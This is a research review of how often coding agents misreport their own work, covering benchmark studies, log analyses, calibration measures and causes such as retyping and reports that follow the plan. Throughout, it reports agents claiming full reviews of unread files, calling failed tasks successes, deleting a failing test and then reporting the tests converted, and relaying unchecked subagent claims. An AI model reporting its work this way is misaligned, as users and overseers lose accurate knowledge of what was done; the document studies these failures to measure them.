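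Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 saw text from 1 of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175. One of the other 46 contained a planted defect, which it missed. On the same task, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but this was misleading because it had never looked inside 85 of them.

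In a different run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of them line by line, and it described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### Defects behind a claim of full coverage

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm or an interface that returned full payment card numbers. A user who reads that the agent reviewed everything will reasonably assume there are no defects beyond those it reported.

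Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects (720 of 1,237), compared with 32.4% (342 of 1,055) for agents that saw part of every file. Unread files explain most of this gap. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, and only 1.8% otherwise. The false claim didn't itself cause the misses, but it conceals the gap.

Agents that told users their review was partial missed even more of the defects, 76.8%. Many of these runs were on the mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to spot.

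### What delegation changed

Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

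Despite that rise, misleading reviews were less common with subagents. Multiplying the shares by the number of incomplete reviews gives about 276 misleading reviews without subagents (46% of all runs) and 183 with them (31%). With subagents, the main agent rarely disclosed that a review was incomplete, perhaps because an agent that collects summaries from its subagents has no record of what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement of a related fault, that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

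### How far the benchmark generalises

OverclaimBench doesn't measure how often agents mislead people in general. Its designers made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler material didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results for Claude models. The prompts also asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, which an ordinary report might leave out.

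The benchmark is lenient in other respects, since it doesn't require agents to read whole files. Only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had read 57% of their lines. The benchmark counted this as a complete review because the model had seen part of each proof.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each incomplete review by whether it made a false claim about its gap, admitted the gap or didn't mention it. The researchers repeated this eight times for every incomplete review, and all eight classifications matched for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between a false claim and an omission. Both count as misleading, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more reliable than the split between them.

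The comparison between models is less reliable because they didn't all run in the same software. The Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models each ran in their own company's coding tool, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Running a company's models in its own tool matches how people use them, but makes it hard to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the tool's instructions and features. The GPT-5.6 models also predate GPT-6.

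### Failed tasks reported as successes

Researchers can also compare an agent's closing statement with a benchmark's check of whether the task succeeded. Advani (2026) did this in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using existing records from two benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds and flight changes, and a program checks the database afterward. Eight models produced 1,730 failed runs. In 616 of these (35.6%), the agent claimed success, for example by reporting a refund that wasn't in the database. In another 753, it admitted the failure or handed the request to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

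The share was 45% for airlines and 47% for shops, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, though the telecoms tasks may differ in other ways.

On the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents use personal apps for email, payments and shopping, then record their own success or failure in a database. Of 1,879 failed runs, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. The models were GPT-4o and others of its time, so this figure is more useful as a historical record than as a guide to current agents. Advani excluded agent designs that always recorded success, because those records were not evidence of how the agents judged their work.

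### Anthropic's review of its own sessions

Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions in which its own staff used a model. It found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it falsely reported that it had done or verified something. If each case came from a different session, these would be 4.6% and 1.8% of sessions.

Mythos 5's claim that the revenue workflow was "verified end-to-end" is an example of false verification, because the model had never run the workflow. Its report that the software release was free of errors is closer to a guess stated as fact, because it had searched for only one type of error. When the user later asked in that session whether an alert was related to the release, the model conceded that it had repeated a subagent's claim without checking the times. The alert had come three and a half minutes before the release, so the release couldn't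 have caused it.

This was the third time in one review that the user's doubts had exposed a real mistake. The user worked at Anthropic, which built the model, and was presumably more alert to such mistakes than most users. Anthropic presents these sessions as examples of how Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers, so it had a reason to choose clear failures.

### Complaints in developers' logs

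Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Only violations of the developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreadings of the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common.

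The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions, though some sessions had several. The count excludes false reports that nobody challenged.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Part of that growth may come from command-line sessions becoming more common later in the period, since misreporting accounted for 26.66% of complaints about command-line agents and 20.36% of complaints about agents built into code editors. The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

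In the delegation experiment, the more capable models in each family were about as likely as the less capable ones to mislead after an incomplete review.

### Severe and ordinary overselling

The research organisation Transluce examined many of the same public sessions, along with sessions from its own staff. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines overselling as leaving a reasonable user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, when an accurate report would have been easy. A language model classified each transcript by whether it contained overselling and whether the overselling was severe. Severe cases were either flagrant, such as invented test results, or consequential, such as a false report about code that had gone live without review.

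The model found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions but severe overselling in only 1.8%. In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, it found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%.

Zhang (2026) describes an agent that was asked to update a set of tests. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page. It had written the link and deployed the code successfully, and the user could check by glancing at the menu, so this counted as overselling but not as severe.

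Transluce's staff read samples of the severe verdicts and revised the rules several times to reduce false alarms. They were less able to detect omissions, because confirming that something is missing requires checking the whole transcript. The rates therefore probably miss some misleading omissions.

### Why the rates range from 2% to 80%

These results look contradictory mainly because they are percentages of different things.

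| Source | Percentage of | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | Claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap | 80.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with a recorded outcome | Recording success | 75.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed runs | Claiming success | 35.6% |
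| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' complaints | Misreporting of the agent's own work | 22.6% |
| Transluce, public sessions | Sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Internal sessions | Falsely reporting work as done or verified | At most 1.8% |

The rate of misreporting can change greatly depending on which runs are counted. Agents falsely claimed success in 35.6% of failed tau2-bench runs, but in only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded. In OverclaimBench, misleading reviews made up 54.6% of all runs. Anthropic's code-summary test, like the 35.6% figure, covers only cases where there is a failure to report. The model summarises a transcript full of visible failures, and the test measures how often it leaves one out. The result is weak evidence of how often users receive such summaries.

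The share of reports that contain a false claim is higher than the share of claims that are false. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of their reports. The detector's published error rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, about 70% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim if these were spread at random. The actual share was under 40%, so unfaithful claims tend to cluster in the same reports. A user who finds one therefore has good reason to check the other claims in that report.

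The rate depends just as much on how severe a case must be to count. In the public sessions, Transluce's rate of overselling falls from 34.7% to 1.8% when only severe cases are included. If an agent wrote "every other byte is unchanged" without comparing the letter with the original, that could count as overselling, because Transluce's rules cover unsupported certainty. It probably wouldn't count as severe unless something serious depended on the exact bytes, such as a signed release that had already gone out. False claims that text is unchanged can therefore be frequent even when the rate of severe overselling is low.

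How often researchers find misreporting depends heavily on whose sessions they examine. Transluce used the same judge and rules on both of its collections and found overselling six times as often in the public sessions. The users, tasks, instructions and mix of models all differed, so the study can't separate their effects. The results from public sessions also aren't independent of one another, because Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and Transluce all drew on SWE-chat. The developers whose sessions it contains chose to publish their logs, and nearly 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated from it came from Claude models.

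For a developer doing similar work, the 37% from Yang and colleagues is the most relevant estimate of how likely a report is to contain something false or unsupported. It doesn't apply to a single claim such as "the output is byte-identical", because the reliability of that claim depends heavily on whether the agent ran `cmp`.

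## Calibration of statements about one's own output

An agent can write "the output is byte-identical" whether or not it has run `cmp`, and the user can't tell from the sentence alone whether it did. Users could still rely on such claims if models made them only when they were very likely to be right. Whether models do so is a question of calibration, which is how closely a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right.

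A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) writes the condition for a model as

P(Y′ = Y | P(Y′ | X) = p) = p,

where X is the input, Y′ is the model's prediction and Y is the correct answer. In words, of all the predictions that the model makes with confidence p, a share p are right. The condition concerns many predictions taken together. One false claim made with 95% confidence doesn't show that the 95% was wrong.

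### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort claims into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc(b) is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared distance between each confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

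Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect. A speaker who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims at 95% confidence, of which 90 are true, and another 100 at 60%, of which 50 are true. Its ECE is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.075, and its Brier score is about 0.18. A second model gives 70% for all 200 claims, and 140 of them are true. Its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.21, because it gives every claim the same percentage. Those percentages don't help a reader decide which claims to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its true claims from its false ones.

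### Claims without a percentage

A flat assertion such as "The rest of the file is unchanged" gives no confidence level. The simplest way to score it is to treat it as 100% confidence. The ECE and the Brier score then both equal the share of these assertions that are false, so 5 false ones in 100 give 0.05. This is rather strict, since few people who say "the shop is open" mean that they are completely certain.

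A milder method is to fix a threshold t and call the assertions overconfident if the share that are true is below t. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest stating the threshold in the prompt and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and otherwise to say "I don't know". Testers can then vary t and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

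How confident a model should be before making a claim about its output depends on what a reader will assume. The threshold should be very high for "byte-identical", because `cmp` can check this in under a second and most readers will think that somebody ran it. A lower threshold would be fair for "this should fix the crash", which is much harder to check.

Testers can also ask the model afterward how sure it was, but a user who read only the original sentence never sees the answer.

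### The same 95% for two relations

In a hypothetical example, a model tidies 100 short Python programs, with instructions to leave alone any that are already tidy. Afterward, 90 programs are functionally equivalent to the originals, and 40 of those are also byte-identical because the model found nothing to change. The model says with 95% confidence that each new version is "identical" to the old one.

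| Meaning of "identical" | True claims | Gap from 95% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally equivalent | 90 of 100 | 5 points | 0.09 |
| Byte-identical | 40 of 100 | 55 points | 0.54 |

Both rows use the same files, claims and confidence. The model is slightly overconfident if its claims are read as claims of equivalence, but if they are read as claims of identity, its Brier score is more than twice what it would get by assigning 50% to every claim.

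Identity can never be the more probable of the two. Under the same conditions, two byte-identical programs do the same thing, so every identical pair is also an equivalent pair:

P(identical) ≤ P(equivalent)

A model that is 90% sure of equivalence therefore contradicts itself if it is 95% sure of identity, and nobody needs to look at the files to see this. The two probabilities are related by

P(identical) = P(equivalent) × P(identical | equivalent),

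which in the example is 0.90 × 40/90 = 0.40. Running the programs provides evidence about the first factor but hardly any about the second. Suppose the agent had a perfect test of equivalence and used it to discard the 10 programs that had changed their behaviour. Of the remaining 90, only 40 would be byte-identical, so the chance of identity would have risen from 40% to just 44%. An agent can thus have excellent grounds for "equivalent" while "byte-identical" is still more likely false than true.

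The same problem arises with other properties of code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration* points out that most earlier work measured confidence on general tasks or on whether code functions correctly, not on whether it is secure. A model could be well calibrated about whether a login page works but badly calibrated about whether an intruder can get past it. A developer who learns from experience to trust the model on whether code works may then trust it too much on whether code is secure.

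### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, so researchers can measure its confidence without asking it anything. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) looks for measures of this general kind that can identify which parts of a program are likely to need changes. The researchers determined which parts were faulty by repairing model-written programs for more than 1,000 problems and verifying the repairs with hidden tests.

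Raw confidence can be higher for good code than for bad even if it is too high or too low overall. Platt scaling can then correct it by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts the raw values into observed frequencies. The quality of the correction depends on the labels used to fit the curve. Fitting it to the tidied programs with equivalence as the label would lower the 95% to 90%, which is right for equivalence but still 50 points too high for identity.

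Token probabilities are harder to interpret for a sentence in a closing report than for a multiple-choice answer. After "the two files are byte-", a model might give "identical" a probability of 99% because hardly any other word fits. That probability measures how predictable the word is, not how likely the files are to match. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the whole answer is one letter.

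Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good responses. They also explain why pretraining should favour calibration. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, and suppose that someone multiplies all of those probabilities by a factor s and rescales the total to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the average penalty is

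(probability the model gives to A) − (true probability of A).

If the model gives A too much probability in total, a slightly smaller s will reduce the penalty, so training should remove most of the error. Kalai and colleagues note that this is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error (ECE) because it concerns only one threshold. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises something else.

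### Percentages that a model states

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is the best-known early work on whether models can judge their own answers. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that both a model's replies to questions and its internal activations help predict whether it is right. It predates today's coding agents, and later results on the confidence models express to users are less encouraging.

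In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models list specific claims about their own work as agents. For each claim, the models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 and their evidence, such as a passing test or a note that nobody had checked the claim. Bui treats the numbers as the models' own estimates, not as calibrated probabilities.

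When a user complained without giving details, agents working without such a list lowered their confidence by the same amount whether or not their work was correct. In one case, an agent's code passed all 153 tests, but after a complaint that named no failing case, the agent rewrote the code and broke three of them. In one set of patch reviews, mistaken criticism led the models to abandon correct work 9% to 28% of the time.

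An agent can reasonably lose some confidence when a user complains, because users presumably complain more often about broken code than about working code. But an agent with 153 passing tests has much stronger evidence than one with none, so its confidence should fall less. Lowering confidence by the same amount regardless of the evidence can still make calibration look better. If 80 of 100 patches are correct and complaints lower the agent's confidence in each from 95% to 80%, its expected calibration error falls from 0.15 to 0, even though its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect patches.

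### Hedges and plain statements

Most users see only the wording of an answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how well wording distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in question answering by models. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge and only 2.1% used assertive wording. Most were ordinary statements that sounded like the correct answers.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer more carefully, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is right. The models' wording had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. This standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded with more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half.

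In these figures, unhedged answers were right 59.8% of the time, so a reader who took each one as 95% likely to be right would have been about 35 points too confident. The models were answering questions, not reporting on files, so this rate shouldn't be applied to claims like "byte-identical".

Some questions left out what they referred to, so a model that answered one had to guess what the user meant. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time. The model stated its assumption or mentioned the missing context before answering in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). An agent makes a similar omission when it writes "identical" without saying whether it means the source, the output or the parsed rows.

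### Submitting a patch

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) compared how often coding agents submit a solution with how often the solution works. The 50 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a patch fixes the bug. Four models attempted each task five times, and the results below come from these 1,000 runs. Another 750 runs used extra prompts.

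| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Submitted patches that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs and fixed the bug in 44% of them. In Mehta's study, "submitted" means only that the agent returned a patch that wasn't empty. Submitting a patch suggests that the agent had nothing better to offer, but the agent claims little by it about whether the patch works. Mehta didn't score what the models wrote about their patches. Counting each submission as a claim, with 100% confidence, that the bug was fixed would give GPT-5 an ECE of 0.56, but that figure would rest on a confidence the models never stated.

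Not submitting is just as hard to interpret, because a model may have failed to finish rather than judged that the answer is unknown. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but a detector for repeated commands flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted. On one of them, Gemini failed to finish in all five runs because it repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything.

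For almost every task, a model fixed the bug either in all five repeated runs or in none. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed. Researchers often estimate confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. This result suggests that agreement can be misleading, because an agent may misread a bug report the same way each time. Mehta adds that the failed patches for a task resembled one another far more than they resembled patches for other tasks. This is weak evidence of a shared misreading, since any two attempts on the same bug will tend to edit the same lines.

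The 750 additional runs used a prompt either to explain the bug before editing or to write a failing test first. GPT-5 fixed 46.0% of bugs with the first prompt and 44.0% with the second, compared with 44.4% with neither. It still submitted a patch in more than 97% of runs.

A smaller experiment comes closer to an identity claim. Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report, so the agent should have left every file unchanged. Agents submitted a change anyway in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 did best, at 60%. The experiment covered only ten tasks and counted any edit as a failure, even an added comment. Still, the agents could have found out that the bug report was out of date by trying to reproduce the bug.

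### A command the model has never seen

Anthropic tests whether a model admits what it doesn't know by having the user ask for the exact command to run a tool that did not appear in the model's training data. In one version, the model cannot look the command up, so the only good response is to say that it doesn't know. Claude Mythos 5 did this in every case.

In the other version, the user quotes a teammate's example that contains a subtle mistake, and the model has tools to check it. Mythos 5 did worse on this version than the older Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to read the documentation first. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the faulty command and correct itself afterward. This order matters far more when a command deletes files than when it only lists them.

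In July 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a later version of the test that focuses on commands that might change the system's state. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum, but the system card that gives this score also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

A near-perfect score doesn't rule out overconfidence elsewhere, likely for two reasons. First, Anthropic describes tests of this kind as simple "toy" evaluations that are much shorter than the tasks on which such failures are most likely. Second, the right response is always to admit ignorance or check first, so a model that did this for every command, including `ls`, would get full marks. A test of calibration would have to include commands that the model knows well and should simply state.

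### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist partly because of how the field evaluates models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so a model that guesses whenever p is above zero will outscore an otherwise equal model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, the source of Mehta's tasks, where returning no patch scores the same as returning a bad one. GPT-5 submitted something every time, which is the best strategy for an agent aiming for the highest score.

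Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

The mathematics is simple and correct, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't establish that benchmark grading makes real models guess. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with the survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that changes the grading and measures the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument but adds another cause, which is that the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

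It is also unclear how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Anthropic already reports correct answers minus incorrect ones on factual questions, with zero for abstaining, which corresponds to t = 0.5. On one such benchmark, Opus 5's rate of correct answers was 11% higher than that of Opus 4.8, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 gained 5 points overall. With t = 0.9, the same change would be a loss of 43 points. Anthropic's September 2026 model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is about the same. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do, but consider it impractical to set one for every use.

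The argument explains less about self-reports, because SWE-bench runs tests on the patch and ignores what the agent says about it. This grading can explain why an agent submits a doubtful patch, but not why the agent then calls the output "byte-identical" instead of "the same on the five inputs I tried". The weaker claim would not have lowered its score. The stronger claim can only be explained by something that rewards the report itself, such as training that favours reports that look successful.

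An agent also needs more options than answering or saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") incomplete. A report such as "The parsed rows match, and I haven't compared the bytes" is useful but fits none of them well.

An agent can often check a claim about its own output. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because no pattern lets it work them out. Whether two files on a user's disk match is at least as hard to know from training, which can't have included files an agent has just written. But the agent can compare the files with `cmp`, which almost never fails when both exist. Search is less reliable for obscure birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues point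 out that a model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess when the search fails.

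## Why models claim more than they have checked

An agent that reports "byte-identical" without running `cmp` has skipped one of the easiest checks available. The cause could be what the model can see, how it writes its report, how its developers trained it, or several of these at once. Nearly all of the evidence concerns misreporting in general rather than false claims of exactness.

### Line endings that never reach the model

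A model receives tokens and has no direct access to the bytes behind them. One token may stand for a whole word, so the tokens for `id,name` don't show how many bytes the text takes up on disk. The two ways of writing é produce different tokens, but a model that has learned to treat both as the same letter can easily miss the difference, as a human reader would.

Line endings can disappear even earlier. A model could notice a carriage return in its prompt, since tokens can represent one. But if the harness uses Python to read files in text mode, the carriage returns are gone before the model receives anything. The 14-byte and 16-byte CSV files then produce the same tokens, so the model can't tell them apart by reading them.

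No published study appears to measure how often agents overlook line endings. The closest evidence concerns white space in edits. Many agents edit files with a tool that replaces one passage with another, and it works only if the agent quotes the old passage exactly. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) reports that such edits often fail because the white space or formatting doesn't match. When GPT-5-mini lost a tool that edits code by its structure and had only this kind of replacement left, its costs rose by 38.7% but its accuracy fell by just 1.4 percentage points. The agents mostly completed their edits after more attempts. These mismatches are fairly harmless for keeping text identical, because a failed replacement leaves the file unchanged.

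Poor access explains why a claim about bytes is false, but not why the model makes it. A model that can't see line endings could leave them out of its report. Poor access also doesn't explain most false claims about actions. In OverclaimBench, for example, some agents claimed to have read files that they never opened, though they could have.

### Retyping where a person would paste

A person who moves a function to another file normally cuts and pastes it, and the software carries over every character. An agent often writes the function out again in the new file and deletes the original function. The model predicts every token of the "moved" function anew, using the original as a guide.

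Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, describes an outage that began this way. During a refactoring, a model moved code from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue`. In simplified form, the difference looks like this:

```python
while True:
    item, error = fetch_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break          # after the move: continue
    handle(item)
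```

The original logs the error once and stops, because `break` leaves the loop. The new version uses `continue`, which starts the next iteration, so it logs the error forever if the error persists. In the real system, this infinite loop caused a crash. Schneier calls this a failure of processing integrity and considers the wider problem much harder to solve than this one bug.

A reader's comment under the post says the tool's developer responded by letting the model copy and paste. Another commenter was surprised that the team had relied on a manual code review. A one-word change is hard to spot in an ordinary diff, which shows moved code as deleted lines in one file and added lines in another, without marking the word that differs. Schneier doesn't record what the model reported, but even the word "moved" suggests to most programmers that the code is otherwise the same.

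### Exact copying in recent models

Small error rates add up over a long copy. If a model gets each token right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, the chance that all N tokens are right is

(1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN).

If a model makes one error per 10,000 tokens on average, it copies 1,000 tokens perfectly 90% of the time, but 10,000 tokens only 37% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this to explain why models copy short data tables well but fail beyond a certain length. Training minimises the average error per token, and a model that is 99.99% accurate has almost nothing left to improve by that measure. Training that rewards concise, helpful answers may also lead a model to summarise long data when it should copy it.

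In practice, errors are far from independent because they depend heavily on what the model is copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made up of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, although these were far shorter than the models' limits. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

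The researchers had chosen repetitive strings because they suspected that models copy by matching. To choose the next token, a model would find an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and write whatever followed them. This works in random text, where most stretches of a few words occur only once, but in `0110 0110 0110` every stretch has several matches. To test the idea, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 long, then flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

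Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy random letters almost flawlessly but often overrun or stop early on long runs of one letter. They also proved that some models can't avoid this. In these models, position affects only how strongly one token attends to another, and beyond a certain distance the effect no longer changes. Because of rounding, after a long enough run, adding another identical letter doesn't change the model's next prediction at all. A model that correctly writes the last letter of the run will therefore keep writing that letter. Most current models encode position differently, so the proof doesn't cover them, though small models of that type also failed on long runs in the experiments.

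This research makes retyping a good explanation for damage to long rows of dashes, repetitive tables and padded data. Retyping explains the outage less well, because swapping `break` for `continue` isn't a counting error. Retyping can also damage ordinary passages. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested copying of long passages from the model's input and found errors inside the copied passages and near their boundaries.

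Retyping can't be the whole cause of false identity claims. In the letter example, the agent never retyped the other 399 lines, but their carriage returns still disappeared. When an agent does retype a file, its transcript shows this, which is a reason to compare the two versions before calling them the same.

### Reports that follow the plan

The closing report is new text that the model writes after a long transcript, and the model may start it before the work is done. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) recorded each step agents took while analysing a data set. Many began the report mid-analysis and updated it as they went. About 23.5% edited the script containing their final analysis after starting the report. Unless those agents also revised the affected sentences, their reports would describe an older version of the script.

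*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the largest study of how agents' reports relate to what happened. It covers 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat, the collection used to calculate several of the published rates of misreporting. For each session, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its closing report. To make these comparable, they reduced each to a list of steps of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

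On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This figure is low mostly because reports are short and the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with those numbers can't score above 7%, however accurate it is. For example, "All 225 tests pass" covers a lot of work but counts as one match. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) avoids this problem by checking which questions about the state of a task a reader could answer from the report and which they could answer from the record of execution.

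The more interesting result concerns reports that resemble the plan. Let LCS be the length of the longest series of steps that two lists share in the same order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure how far an agent departed from its plan, and how much closer the report is to the plan than to the log, as

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (number of steps in the plan),

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (number of steps in the report).

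Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run the tests. Its log shows that it reads, writes, reads again and writes again. It then reports that it made the change and ran the tests. The plan and the log share two of three steps, so divergence is 1/3. Both steps in the report are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so repair is 1/2.

Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose as agents diverged further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and when they diverged most, their reports tended to look more like the plan than like what happened.

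Part of this correlation comes from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, everything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The highest possible repair score rises as divergence grows. Controlling for the lengths of the lists left the result almost unchanged, but it wouldn't fully remove this effect. Scoring each report against the plan and log of an unrelated session would show how much of the correlation remains.

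### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims directly. They used a language model to check whether anything in the log supported a claim when simple rules couldn't match it to an action. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
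| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coding agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. Given how often each gave the answer "supported", about 45 agreements would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model was also too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims compared with 36% in the human coding. The researchers still report the model's overall figure, that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but draw no conclusions from it. They were right not to, and the low agreement is a warning for other studies that use a language model as judge without this kind of check. In a separate check of how well it extracted plans, the model passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

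The claims judged by hand are more informative than the rate. One report included the claim "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another included the claim that the agent had pushed its changes, but the log ended with a command that shows the state of the repository. In both cases, the report described the step that would normally come next.

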